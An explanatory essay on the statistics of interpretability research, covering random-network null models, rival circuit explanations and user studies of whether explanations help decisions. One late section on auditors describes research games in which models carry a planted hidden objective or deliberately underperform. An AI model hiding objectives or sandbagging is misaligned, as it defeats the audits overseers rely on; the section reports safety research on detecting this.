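*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, takes its title from a 2009 study in which chance produced a finding. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time picked out places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. A scan divides the brain into many small cells, and the analysis tests each one. If 10,000 cells contain only noise, about 500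 will pass a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate. The salmon's brain appeared active because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests.

The interpretability paper repeats the demonstration on a BERT with random numbers in place of its learned weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this untrained network and averaged each layer's activations over each sentence. They looked for correlations between the main directions of variation in each layer and whether the sentence was positive or negative. Several correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing.

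These two results probably have different causes. The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, and they expect that it would remove the correlations. The probe is a harder case because it may have found real information in the activations, though that information comes only from the words in the input. An untrained network still gives each word its own list of numbers, and traces of that list survive the random layers, so a probe can learn that sentences containing "awful" tend to be negative.

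### Four ways for a finding to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that people often lump together as "fragility". Here they are for the spam filter:

| Problem | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Another seed or sample gives different top words | Repeated runs, intervals, corrections for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best list of five keywords predicts only 70 per cent of the filter's verdicts | Reporting the poor fit, or allowing other kinds of explanation |
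| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible circuits both reproduce every verdict | Tests that separate them, or reporting both |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can read "asks for money" from the activations, and the paper claims that the filter uses this | Comparison networks, interventions or a narrower claim |

More data reduces only the first problem. With ten times as many messages, the researchers would know the probe's accuracy more precisely, but still not whether the filter uses the information the probe detects. The untrained BERT case involves both the first problem and the last. The paper treats non-identifiability as the most serious of the four because neither larger samples nor better statistics remove it.

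### Choosing a null model

A null model is a comparison system that lacks the mechanism the researchers are looking for. Neuroscientists can rarely build one, but anyone with a copy of a neural network can make several kinds:

| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The same network with random weights throughout | Does the finding depend on anything the network learned? |
| Trained word vectors followed by random layers | Do the layers add anything to what the word vectors already contain? |
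| One block of layers reset to random weights | Does the finding depend on what this block learned? |
| Activations rotated at random, so that each neuron becomes a mixture of all of them | Does the finding depend on these particular neurons? |
| Shuffled labels | Could the method find this much pattern in meaningless labels? |
| An earlier checkpoint from training | How much of the finding was already there before training finished? |

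An easy null model can make a weak finding look strong. The probe on the untrained BERT would probably beat shuffled labels because the words themselves carry sentiment, but beating them wouldn't show that BERT had learned anything. Rotation is a good test of the claim that a single neuron has a meaning, but it is useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can undo the rotation and get the same score. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT with random directions, which looked as meaningful as the neurons.

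### A test with 20 null models

Suppose a probe finds payment requests in the filter's activations with 84 per cent accuracy. The researchers make 20 copies of the filter with fresh random weights, train a new probe on each copy and score it in the same way. The null scores average 75 per cent, and the highest is 79. With $B$ null models, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at least as high as the real one}}{B+1}$$

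Here the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The formula adds the 1s to count the real filter along with the null models. If training made no difference, the real filter would be one more random draw, and each of the 21 scores would be equally likely to be the highest. The real filter would then score highest by chance one time in 21, so no result from 20 null models can justify a smaller p-value. Without the 1s, the formula would give zero, which would wrongly imply that 20 comparisons can rule out chance.

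At least 20 null models are needed to get a p-value below 0.05, because with 19 the lowest possible p-value is exactly 0.05. But with 20, if even one null model matched the real score, the p-value would be 2/21, or 0.095, and the finding would not be significant. With 100, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0099, and the p-value would stay below 0.05 even if four null models matched the real score.

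The salmon's problem can return here if the researchers choose the best of 12 layers. A simple correction divides the threshold by 12, but they would then need 240 null models to get below it. If they instead choose the best layer in every null model too, and compare the best real score with the best null scores, 20 null models are enough again.

Papers should also report the size of the difference. The probe beats guessing by 34 points, but the filters with random weights beat guessing by 25 points on average, so only the other nine points are evidence of learning.

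The paper ran this test on real networks, with 100 null models each time. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks, although the gap grew in later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers differed significantly. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information. Much of it is already in the word vectors, so a probe finds it whether or not the network was trained.

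The third experiment tested whether the small language model Pythia-160M has a map of the world. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and this time the null models kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the last few. Training the layers therefore improved the map, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

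### Convincing features in random networks

The same question applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because researchers often judge them by how well people or language models can label their features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. Some copies kept the trained word vectors.

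For each of 100 features sampled from each SAE, one language model wrote a label based on passages in which the feature was active. The model was then given passages with certain words marked and used the label to judge whether those words had activated the feature. If the labels are informative, it should do much better than chance.

The labels for the random networks often scored about as well as those for the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also included a control in which a word got a new random vector each time it appeared. The labels there scored close to chance, so the test does not give high scores to all labels. The scores seem to depend on words having consistent vectors, which they also have in a random network.

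The features themselves differed. In the random networks, they tended to respond to one or a few words, in both early and late layers. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represented more abstract ideas. A label such as "active on the word 'bank'" is easy to write and check, so it can score well even though it describes nothing the network computed.

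Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average label score is not evidence that SAEs learn something from trained networks, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from them. The conclusion is weaker for small models, where the gap between trained and random networks was larger. An earlier study also found that label scores separated the two well when the networks had one layer. All the main results come from one family of models and one collection of text. The results are still a good reason to report the scores for a random network alongside any label scores. Researchers could also report how many different words activate each feature, since this showed a difference that the label scores did not show.

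### When the evidence fits several explanations

A finding that outperforms every null model can still have more than one plausible explanation. If two incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, statisticians say the problem is not identifiable, and collecting more of the same evidence won't help decide between them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this precise with three ingredients: the questions that researchers ask of the model, the explanations they are willing to consider, and a measure of error. For an explanation $e$, the overall error is

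$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[\,D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\,\big]$$

$\mu$ describes which questions the researchers ask and how often, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's real answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures how far apart these two answers are. The problem is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error, ignoring harmless differences such as a change of names.

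The paper's own example works like the earlier spam filter, in which either of two payment-request detectors, A or B, is enough to block a message. Suppose 20 per cent of messages ask for money. There are four possible circuits. The researchers switch off everything outside a circuit and count how often its verdict differs from the full filter's. They can also force A or B on, whatever the message contains. Leaving a component out of a circuit implies that forcing that component on will change nothing.

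| Circuit | Error on ordinary messages | Error when A is forced on | Error when B is forced on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| B only | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three circuits fit the results on ordinary messages equally well. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't settle the choice between A and B, which are interchangeable, and it rules out the only circuit that passes all three tests. Forcing the components on identifies the right circuit because the three circuits then predict different results.

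The example also shows why researchers can't solve the problem by asking fewer questions. Dropping a question never rules out an explanation that already fits perfectly, and explanations the question had ruled out may fit again. When a network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient, the main remedy is to ask more questions, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. For probes and feature attribution, the problem is more often that too many kinds of explanation are allowed, and restricting them helps, for instance by limiting how complicated a probe can be.

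### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks so small that they could try nearly all the candidates. They began with a network that had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function of two on-off inputs that is on when exactly one input is on. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is on and that they are not both on, or by checking whether the first is on without the second and whether the second is on without the first.

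They tested every circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed the logic-gate readings of its neurons that were consistent with the activations, about 536 per circuit and 45,543 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each could be running. Both algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

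The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one.

These counts probably make the problem look worse than it would be in practice. Two circuits count as rivals if they differ by a single connection, which many readers would consider minor. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so an explanation has few cases to fit. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute up to four functions at once, the number of explanations fell significantly. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They did not test language models and acknowledge that the problem may not carry over, but a claim that it disappears in larger networks would need justification.

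### A dispute about shuffling

Non-identifiability has already misled researchers who weren't looking for it. Five objects in a row can be shuffled in 120 ways. One shuffle followed by another always has the same effect as a single shuffle, and mathematicians call a collection with this kind of structure a group. Several teams have trained small networks to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle that combines them.

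Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network does this by looking up a matrix, a grid of numbers that can represent a shuffle, for each of the two shuffles, multiplying the matrices and finding the shuffle that matches the product. Their evidence came from the network's outputs, weights and neurons, and from ablation. For example, two patterns predicted by the theory accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, and removing the rest did not worsen its performance.

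In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of network on the same task and reached what they call "completely different conclusions". They found neurons that sort shuffles into sets, such as all the shuffles that put a particular object in a particular position. Each neuron helps rule out a set, and together the neurons leave only the right answer. The researchers supported this account with interventions on the network.

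In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had correctly described individual neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices move a small set of points onto one another. For one common type of matrix, these are five evenly spaced points, one for each object. This explains why the neurons both fit the matrix theory and sort shuffles into sets.

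They tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. They built an idealised network that followed an explanation exactly, and calculated its margin between the right answer and the wrong ones. They then calculated the most that the real network could differ from the idealised one. Wherever the margin was larger than this maximum difference, the real network had to be right. A good explanation should yield a proof of high accuracy that takes less time than trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles.

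Across 100 networks, the new explanation guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4 per cent, in about a third of the time needed to try every pair. The guarantee was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for the rest. Many of the networks with a guarantee of zero didn't follow the new explanation. Yet every network had the properties that the two earlier teams described, so checking for those properties could not have revealed that some networks worked differently.

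The proof based on the sets explanation guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation, because their proof made pessimistic assumptions wherever the explanation left something open. A more damaging result was that Stander and colleagues' interventions pointed in the same direction when repeated on a network that could not have worked as they proposed. That network was in effect a null model, so the original interventions were only weak evidence for the theory.

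Lan and colleagues point out that both of the first two papers had passed peer review, and they use the dispute to argue that reviewing should continue after publication. Reviewers could have asked each team to run its tests on a network built to work differently. That would have been a reasonable request for such a small network, but it would be much harder to meet for a language model.

### Better methods, simpler explanations or useful ones?

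Some researchers would reply that these failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. They are right about methods with a known fault, such as saliency maps that ignore the weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues in response that many of the fixes so far, including random baselines and limits on the complexity of probes, are statistical remedies introduced one method at a time. The shuffling dispute supports both sides. A better explanation settled much of it, but the researchers discovered that their own explanation was incomplete when they tried to prove it and failed.

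Simplicity is a sensible way to choose between an explanation that needs ten components and one that needs ten thousand, but it works less well when explanations are similar in size. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different account because it needs one more node, and in their experiments simplicity never narrowed the candidates to one. In the spam filter example, it would have led to the wrong answer. A researcher who relies on simplicity should present it as an assumption, because a network that has learned by trial and error may well contain redundant parts.

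A third reply is that an explanation needs only to be useful. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and they don't have to choose between them. Likewise, a user who needs only to predict verdicts on ordinary messages can use either circuit. But suppose a developer accepts the circuit that contains only A, and switches A off to stop the filter blocking genuine invoices. The filter will still block them, because B still works. So usefulness can justify an explanation only for the uses that someone has tested. Those tests also need null models, because a random explanation might have been just as useful.

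### Reporting the alternatives

The paper does not ask everyone to write out its formula, and it exempts exploratory work and studies of what people understand. From other researchers, it wants an account of the three ingredients and of the alternatives. In practice, a paper should state:

- which behaviour and inputs it explains, which kinds of explanation the researchers considered, and how they measured error;
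- how much error remains in the best explanation;
- which null models they used, how many, and all the scores, including the size of the difference;
- how much the result varies across seeds, samples and reasonable choices of method;
- which rival explanations they tested, and which ones still fit.

Many of these controls take little compute. Researchers can rotate activations or reset a few layers without retraining the network, and shuffling labels only requires training new probes. SAEs are an exception, because researchers have to train a new one for each random network.

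For the payment-request probe, three sentences would be enough: "The probe was 84 per cent accurate, against an average of 75 per cent for 20 filters with random weights (highest 79, p = 0.048). We chose the best layer separately for each filter. We did not test whether the filter uses this information." If the researchers had found the two detectors but never forced either one on, they should write that A alone, B alone or both together would explain the verdicts, instead of publishing a diagram of whichever circuit their method returned.

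## Do explanations improve what their users do?

An explanation might be faithful, stable and better than every alternative without changing which messages the administrator releases. To find out whether it helps her, researchers have to show it to some people and not to others, then compare what the two groups do. Most papers don't report such an experiment.

### What a study can measure

| Outcome | How to measure it for the spam filter |
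|---|---|
| Predicting the model (simulatability) | Share of new messages for which people correctly guess the filter's verdict |
| Deciding better | Share of messages that people correctly release or keep blocked |
| Relying on the model only when it is right | Share of the filter's correct verdicts that people accept, and share of its wrong verdicts that they reject |
| Finding a fault | Share of people who discover that the filter blocks all mail from one country |
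| Finishing sooner | Minutes per 100 messages, at the same accuracy |
| Reported trust or satisfaction | Answers on a scale from 1 to 5 |

Explanations can increase the trust or satisfaction people report without improving what they do. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies. Explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on their understanding when researchers tested it. About half of the studies of trust found that explanations increased it.

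### How much did the explanation add?

Suppose researchers have administrators judge 100 messages each and get these results, which are invented:

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People alone | 70% |
| The model alone | 80% |
| People shown the model's prediction | 81% |
| People shown the prediction and the explanation | 81.5% |

The explanation added 0.5 points. A paper that compared people who saw both the prediction and the explanation with people working alone would report a gain of 11.5 points, but 11 of those came from the prediction. Readers also need the model's own score. If people with the explanation had scored only 76 per cent, the email service would have done better to let the filter decide alone.

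*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier experiments in which explanations raised people's accuracy. In every one, the model alone was more accurate than the person working with it. In one experiment, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews scored 51.1 per cent alone and 74.6 per cent with the model's help, while the model alone scored 87.0 per cent.

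An average can also hide what people do with the model's mistakes. In the invented example, the filter is right about 80 messages and wrong about 20. The two groups that saw its predictions might have behaved like this:

| People shown | Correct predictions accepted (of 80) | Wrong predictions rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 74 | 7 | 81 |
| Prediction and explanation | 77 | 4.5 | 81.5 |

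The explanation made people more likely to accept the filter's predictions, whether right or wrong. Over-reliance, the share of wrong predictions that people accept, rose from 65 to 77.5 per cent. Their decisions were still half a percentage point more accurate overall, but only because the filter was usually right. If the filter's accuracy fell below about 77 per cent, say on mail from a new customer, and people kept accepting right and wrong predictions at the same rates, the explanation would make their decisions worse.

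A difference of 0.5 points is also very hard to detect. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of finding it at the usual 5 per cent threshold. For a difference of two points, about 100 per group would be enough.

### The floor and the ceiling

Whether half a point is disappointing depends on how much improvement was possible. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, work this out with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty. They calculate how well an ideal decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities would score with different amounts of information.

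The floor is her average score if she knows only how common each answer is. The ceiling is her score if she also sees each case and uses everything in it:

$$R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}_s\big[u(a,s)\big] \qquad R_X = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}_s\big[u(a,s) \mid X = x\big]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the message, $a$ is the action (release or keep blocked), $s$ is the message's true class (spam or genuine), and $u$ is the score for that action and class. If 80 of 100 blocked messages are spam, the floor is 80 per cent, because an administrator can score that by keeping every message blocked without reading any. If half are spam, the floor is 50 per cent.

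Suppose half the items in the invented experiment are spam and the ceiling is 83 per cent. People who saw the prediction already scored 81 per cent, so the explanation could add at most two points. It added half a point, a quarter of what was possible. If the ceiling is 95 per cent, it added half a point out of a possible 14.

An explanation computed from the message and the prediction can't raise this ceiling, because the ideal decision-maker already uses everything in them. It may still help real people notice things they would otherwise overlook. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman points out that the ceiling depends on the task, not on the explanation method. Researchers can estimate it before they recruit participants, and drop a task that leaves no room for improvement.

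Guo and colleagues also ask how much of the useful information people have already found. They give the ideal decision-maker the decisions people made without an explanation, and call the resulting score $R_{A^H}$. It can be much higher than the people's own score. For example, someone who was wrong about every message would score zero, but the ideal decision-maker could reverse all of that person's answers and score 100. The difference $R_X - R_{A^H}$ is the most an explanation could add to the information already in people's decisions.

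These numbers are estimates. Almost every email is unique, so a program that memorised the data would get a perfect score, and the ceiling would appear to be perfect too. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues group similar inputs together and calculate the score on data they held back. Grouping loses detail, so the estimated ceiling may be too low. It may also be too low if people know something that isn't in the data, as when a doctor can see the patient. In that case, Guo and colleagues add people's decisions to the information available to the ideal decision-maker.

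### Understanding a model without using it better

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), the largest of the older studies, tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 participants and registered their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two features or eight, and they saw either its formula or only its output. All of them saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

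For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each person to one of the four versions or to a group with no model. For each of 12 apartments, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at guessing the model's predictions. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. They would have been more accurate on average if they had followed the model. They reported slightly more confidence in it, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, so a researcher relying only on a questionnaire would have seen a benefit that did not appear in their decisions.

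The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued it far too highly because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave the same results.

The researchers suspected that the formulas gave people too much to take in. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the harm from the formula almost disappeared among participants who saw a note that an apartment was unusual, even though the note didn't explain how the model worked.

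The third experiment also used a better measure of reliance, called weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the person's final estimate. If her first estimate is $800,000, the model predicts $1 million and her final estimate is $900,000, the weight is 0.5. This measure separates people who changed their minds from people who already agreed with the model, which a comparison of final answers can't do. Again, the weight did not differ meaningfully between the simple formula and the eight-feature model that showed only its output.

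### People prefer one explanation and do better with another

A simulatability test makes people study the explanation, which they may not do when making a decision. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two situations. Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI's answers about whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The answers were right 75 per cent of the time. The explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

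In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers about meals, and 62 per cent of them preferred explanations that used photographs to those that used ingredient lists. The experiment showed no difference in accuracy between the two kinds of explanation. In the other experiment, 102 people made their own judgements about the meals, and 63 per cent of those who saw explanations preferred the ingredient lists. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw photographs were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those who saw lists.

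Interviewing people may not solve the problem. When the researchers asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the meals, eight preferred the photographs. The researchers suspect that talking made people pay more attention to the explanations than they otherwise would have.

The second experiment also included the right comparison groups. People were right 46 per cent of the time without the AI, 68 per cent with its answer, and 74 per cent with its answer and an explanation. The explanation therefore added six percentage points, which is a good result by the standards of this literature, although the AI alone would have scored 75 per cent.

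But the evidence for those six points is fairly weak. Only 19 people saw answers without explanations. The reported statistics also imply that the test treated all 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the result looks more certain than it is. The researchers did repeat both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

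### Explanations of wrong answers

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from an American law school entrance test. The model got 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the questions right. For the reviews, the researchers paid 5 cents for each correct decision and added a bonus for scores above 90 per cent, which nobody could reach just by copying the model.

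The comparison group saw the model's prediction and its confidence. This is a stronger baseline than the prediction alone, because a low confidence score already gives people a reason to be careful. On beer reviews, people's average accuracy was 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent with the prediction and confidence, and 88 per cent when the display also highlighted the words behind the prediction. No kind of explanation, including those written by an expert, significantly beat the baseline on any task.

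When the model was right, explaining its prediction raised people's accuracy. When it was wrong, the explanation lowered their accuracy on beer reviews and law school questions but raised it by about 5 per cent on book reviews. The researchers suggest that the model's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, so people learned to ignore the model.

They also tried a display that gave the case for a second answer whenever the model was unsure. People followed uncertain predictions less often but did not become more accurate. On beer reviews, though, 70 per cent of people found the AI's help useful when an expert had written these explanations, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the confidence score.

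With about 100 people in each condition, the study could have missed a small gain. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the data and put the effect of highlighting at −1 point for beer reviews (95 per cent interval −2 to 0) and +1 for book reviews (0 to 2). These intervals leave little room for a useful improvement. They also calculated that the explanations contained almost no information that was missing from people's own decisions, and they say their method would have predicted the failure. They made this calculation after seeing the results, so predicting the result of a new study would be a better test.

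In their reanalysis of an experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, most of the gain from highlighting words didn't depend on which words were highlighted. Highlighting the words chosen by the explanation method improved people's accuracy by 10 points (7 to 13), but highlighting random words improved it by 7 points (3 to 10), perhaps because any highlighting made people read more carefully. The intervals overlap, so it is unclear whether the choice of words accounts for the remaining three points. Without the random condition, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the explanation method.

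### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

Explanations have done better at teaching people how a faulty model behaves. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people to study images alongside a model's predictions. Some also saw saliency maps. Everyone then predicted the model's answers for new images without maps. Hiding the maps kept them from giving the predictions away, a problem that Jacovi and Goldberg raised. One control group studied maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image and had nothing to do with the model.

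The researchers scored each method by dividing the accuracy of people who had studied its maps by the accuracy of people who had studied none. The first model told huskies from wolves by the background. Averaged over three sessions, people predicted its answers correctly 62 per cent of the time without having studied maps and 82 per cent after studying GradCAM maps, which scored 1.34. The control maps scored 0.95, so the gain did not come from just having a colourful image to look at. In a leaf classification task, the best methods raised people's accuracy from 75 to about 85 per cent.

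The third task used ordinary photographs, half of which the model had misclassified. No method helped, and people stayed at about 60 per cent. This was the task most like debugging a good model, where the mistakes have no single obvious cause. Colin and colleagues also found that none of the faithfulness scores they checked predicted when a method would be useful.

Predicting a faulty model is easier than realising that it has a fault. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 200 people rated how strongly they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about misleading cues that the classifier might have learned and told the other group nothing. Participants saw one of these:

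- a saliency map made with SmoothGrad;
- the training images that had most influenced the prediction;
- a score from TCAV, a method that measures how much the model depends on a concept chosen by the user;
- the predictions alone.

Without the warning, none of the explanations helped people detect the faulty models. With it, only TCAV helped, and only for visible cues such as a tag or stripes, not for a blurred background. TCAV also needs someone to name the concept first, so it could not have found a cue that nobody suspected. The researchers point out that a practitioner may only have images without the cue, and that explanations of a faulty model and a normal one can look alike on such images.

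*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal spurious cues that users didn't already know about, and proposes a way to compare how well explanation methods do this. But a practitioner usually has only one model, so a measurable difference between the explanations of a sound model and a faulty one doesn't show that she would notice the fault. Testing that requires an experiment with people.

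### More recent studies

All these experiments are several years old, and their models were much weaker than current ones. The newest evidence comes from fraud detection. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. It compared eight versions of Shapley values, which score a feature by its average contribution across different combinations of the other features. The versions differ in what they substitute for a missing feature. In a control condition, people saw no explanation.

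No version of the explanations reliably made people more accurate. The odds ratios for accuracy, where 1 means no change, ran from 0.76 to 1.19, and none was statistically significant. Some versions made people more confident, with odds ratios of up to 1.58, although another left confidence almost unchanged at 1.02. People were less confident with sparser explanations, which researchers often assume are easier to use. Standard automatic scores did not identify the explanations that people found clear.

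The study found no evidence that explanations improved accuracy, but it could easily have missed a benefit of several percentage points. For the version that raised confidence most, the odds ratio for accuracy was 0.99, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.68 to 1.44. If people were right 80 per cent of the time without an explanation, their accuracy could have been between 73 and 85 per cent with one. The researchers also warn of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine uncritically. Higher confidence is only indirect evidence of this bias, and the share of wrong predictions that people accepted would have been a better measure.

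Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that pools results from many experiments on AI-assisted decisions. About half the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve decisions. An average like this can include both tasks where explanations help and tasks where they do harm, as the beer and book reviews show.

Language models now write explanations too. The closest older experiment is Bansal and colleagues' test with law school questions, which used explanations written by people because the researchers found no program that could write reasonable ones. These explanations lowered users' accuracy when the model was wrong. A chatbot's explanations could easily do the same, since it can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer in seconds. But that experiment can't show how often this happens, because chatbots differ from the old model in accuracy and in how people talk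 to them. A new study should give some people only the chatbot's answer and others its answer with reasons, and include enough wrong answers to measure over-reliance.

### Auditors as users

Interpretability researchers build many tools for themselves, so they are users too. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Sam Marks and colleagues (2025), describes an auditing game in which teams with different access to a language model looked for an objective that the organisers had planted in it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the idea to models that deliberately perform below their ability.

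Because the organisers know the answer, they can score an audit objectively. But each team provides only one result, however long it works. If a team with access to the model's internals finds the objective and a team without it fails, the first team may have had better auditors, or it may have found the answer in other material that came with its access. To credit an interpretability tool with the success, the organisers would need to randomly assign several teams of similar skill to work with or without that tool, and give every team the same access to everything else.

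Few organisers can recruit that many teams, but a language model can repeat an audit hundreds of times. Guo and colleagues trained two models, one on data with toxic comments and one on data without them. They asked the language model Qwen3-14B to judge from a piece of text whether the model being audited had been trained on toxic comments. In some conditions, they also gave Qwen3-14B labels for the one to five most important SAE features. Labels for one or two features made no difference to its accuracy, and labels for five raised it by 4 points (3 to 5). The ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from features beyond the third, so the features contained more information than Qwen3-14B used.

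The researchers used Qwen3-14B to simulate human decisions but did not compare it with real auditors, so the results are evidence only about Qwen3-14B. They could still help someone who plans to use that model as an automated auditor. The task was also easier than a real audit, because the model was told which fault to look for.

An audit also shows a limit of the claim that explanations can't raise the ceiling. Two models might give the same output for the same text while their activations differ, and an SAE could reveal that difference. When the question is about the model itself, researchers should include the model's internals when they calculate the ceiling.

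### What to report

A paper with a user study should report:

- how the researchers recruited and paid participants, what expertise participants had, and how many the researchers excluded and why;
- what participants knew about the task, including their possible choices, how the researchers would score them and how common each answer was;
- every condition and how the researchers assigned people to it, with the model's own accuracy on the same cases;
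- the sample size and the smallest difference it could reliably detect;
- the main outcome and the statistical test, both chosen in advance, with allowance for repeated answers from the same person;
- the size of each difference with an interval, separately for cases where the model was right and wrong;
- every outcome the researchers measured, including those that did not change.

Excluding participants can change who a result applies to. In Bansal and colleagues' test with law school questions, 508 people took part, but only 35 per cent passed the screening and finished.

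Hullman warns that researchers often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another. Suppose they tell administrators that losing a genuine message is ten times worse than releasing spam. A sensible administrator will release doubtful messages. If the researchers then score her only on how many decisions she got right, she will look careless, and an explanation that helped her follow the instructions might appear harmful.

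For the spam filter, the results might read: "We randomly assigned 300 email administrators, none with training in machine learning, to see the filter's verdict alone, the verdict with highlighted words or the verdict with random words highlighted. Each judged the same 100 messages. Administrators who saw the real highlighting made on average 0.5 more correct decisions than those who saw the verdict alone (95 per cent interval −0.9 to 1.9, t-test on each person's score, p = 0.48). Those who saw random highlighting made 0.4 more than the verdict-alone group. Administrators accepted 77.5 per cent of the filter's mistakes with real highlighting and 65 per cent with the verdict alone, a difference of 12.5 points (8 to 17)."

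This null result for accuracy is informative because the researchers had said before the study that a gain of fewer than five correct decisions would count as failure, and the interval rules out a gain of five or more. With only eight people per group, the interval would have run from about −5 to +6, and they could not have told whether the highlighting had failed.

### Cost and transfer

User studies with online workers can be cheap. Colin and colleagues paid participants $1.40 each and estimate that testing one method on one task costs about $50. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid $2.50 each, or $3,125 for the 1,250 people in their first experiment. Professionals cost much more, and online workers can't replace them when the claim is about radiologists. Researchers can collect more data from each professional, as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did by having each person complete about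 100 reviews. Guo and colleagues also advise running a small pilot without explanations first. If people already decide almost as well as possible in the pilot, there is no reason to pay for the full study.

A harder objection to answer is that results from one study often don't hold elsewhere. When the model's prediction was wrong, explanations had opposite effects for beer reviews and book reviews. Saliency maps that helped with huskies and wolves did not help with ordinary photographs. A single study therefore supports only a claim about similar people doing a similar task, and a broader claim needs several tasks.

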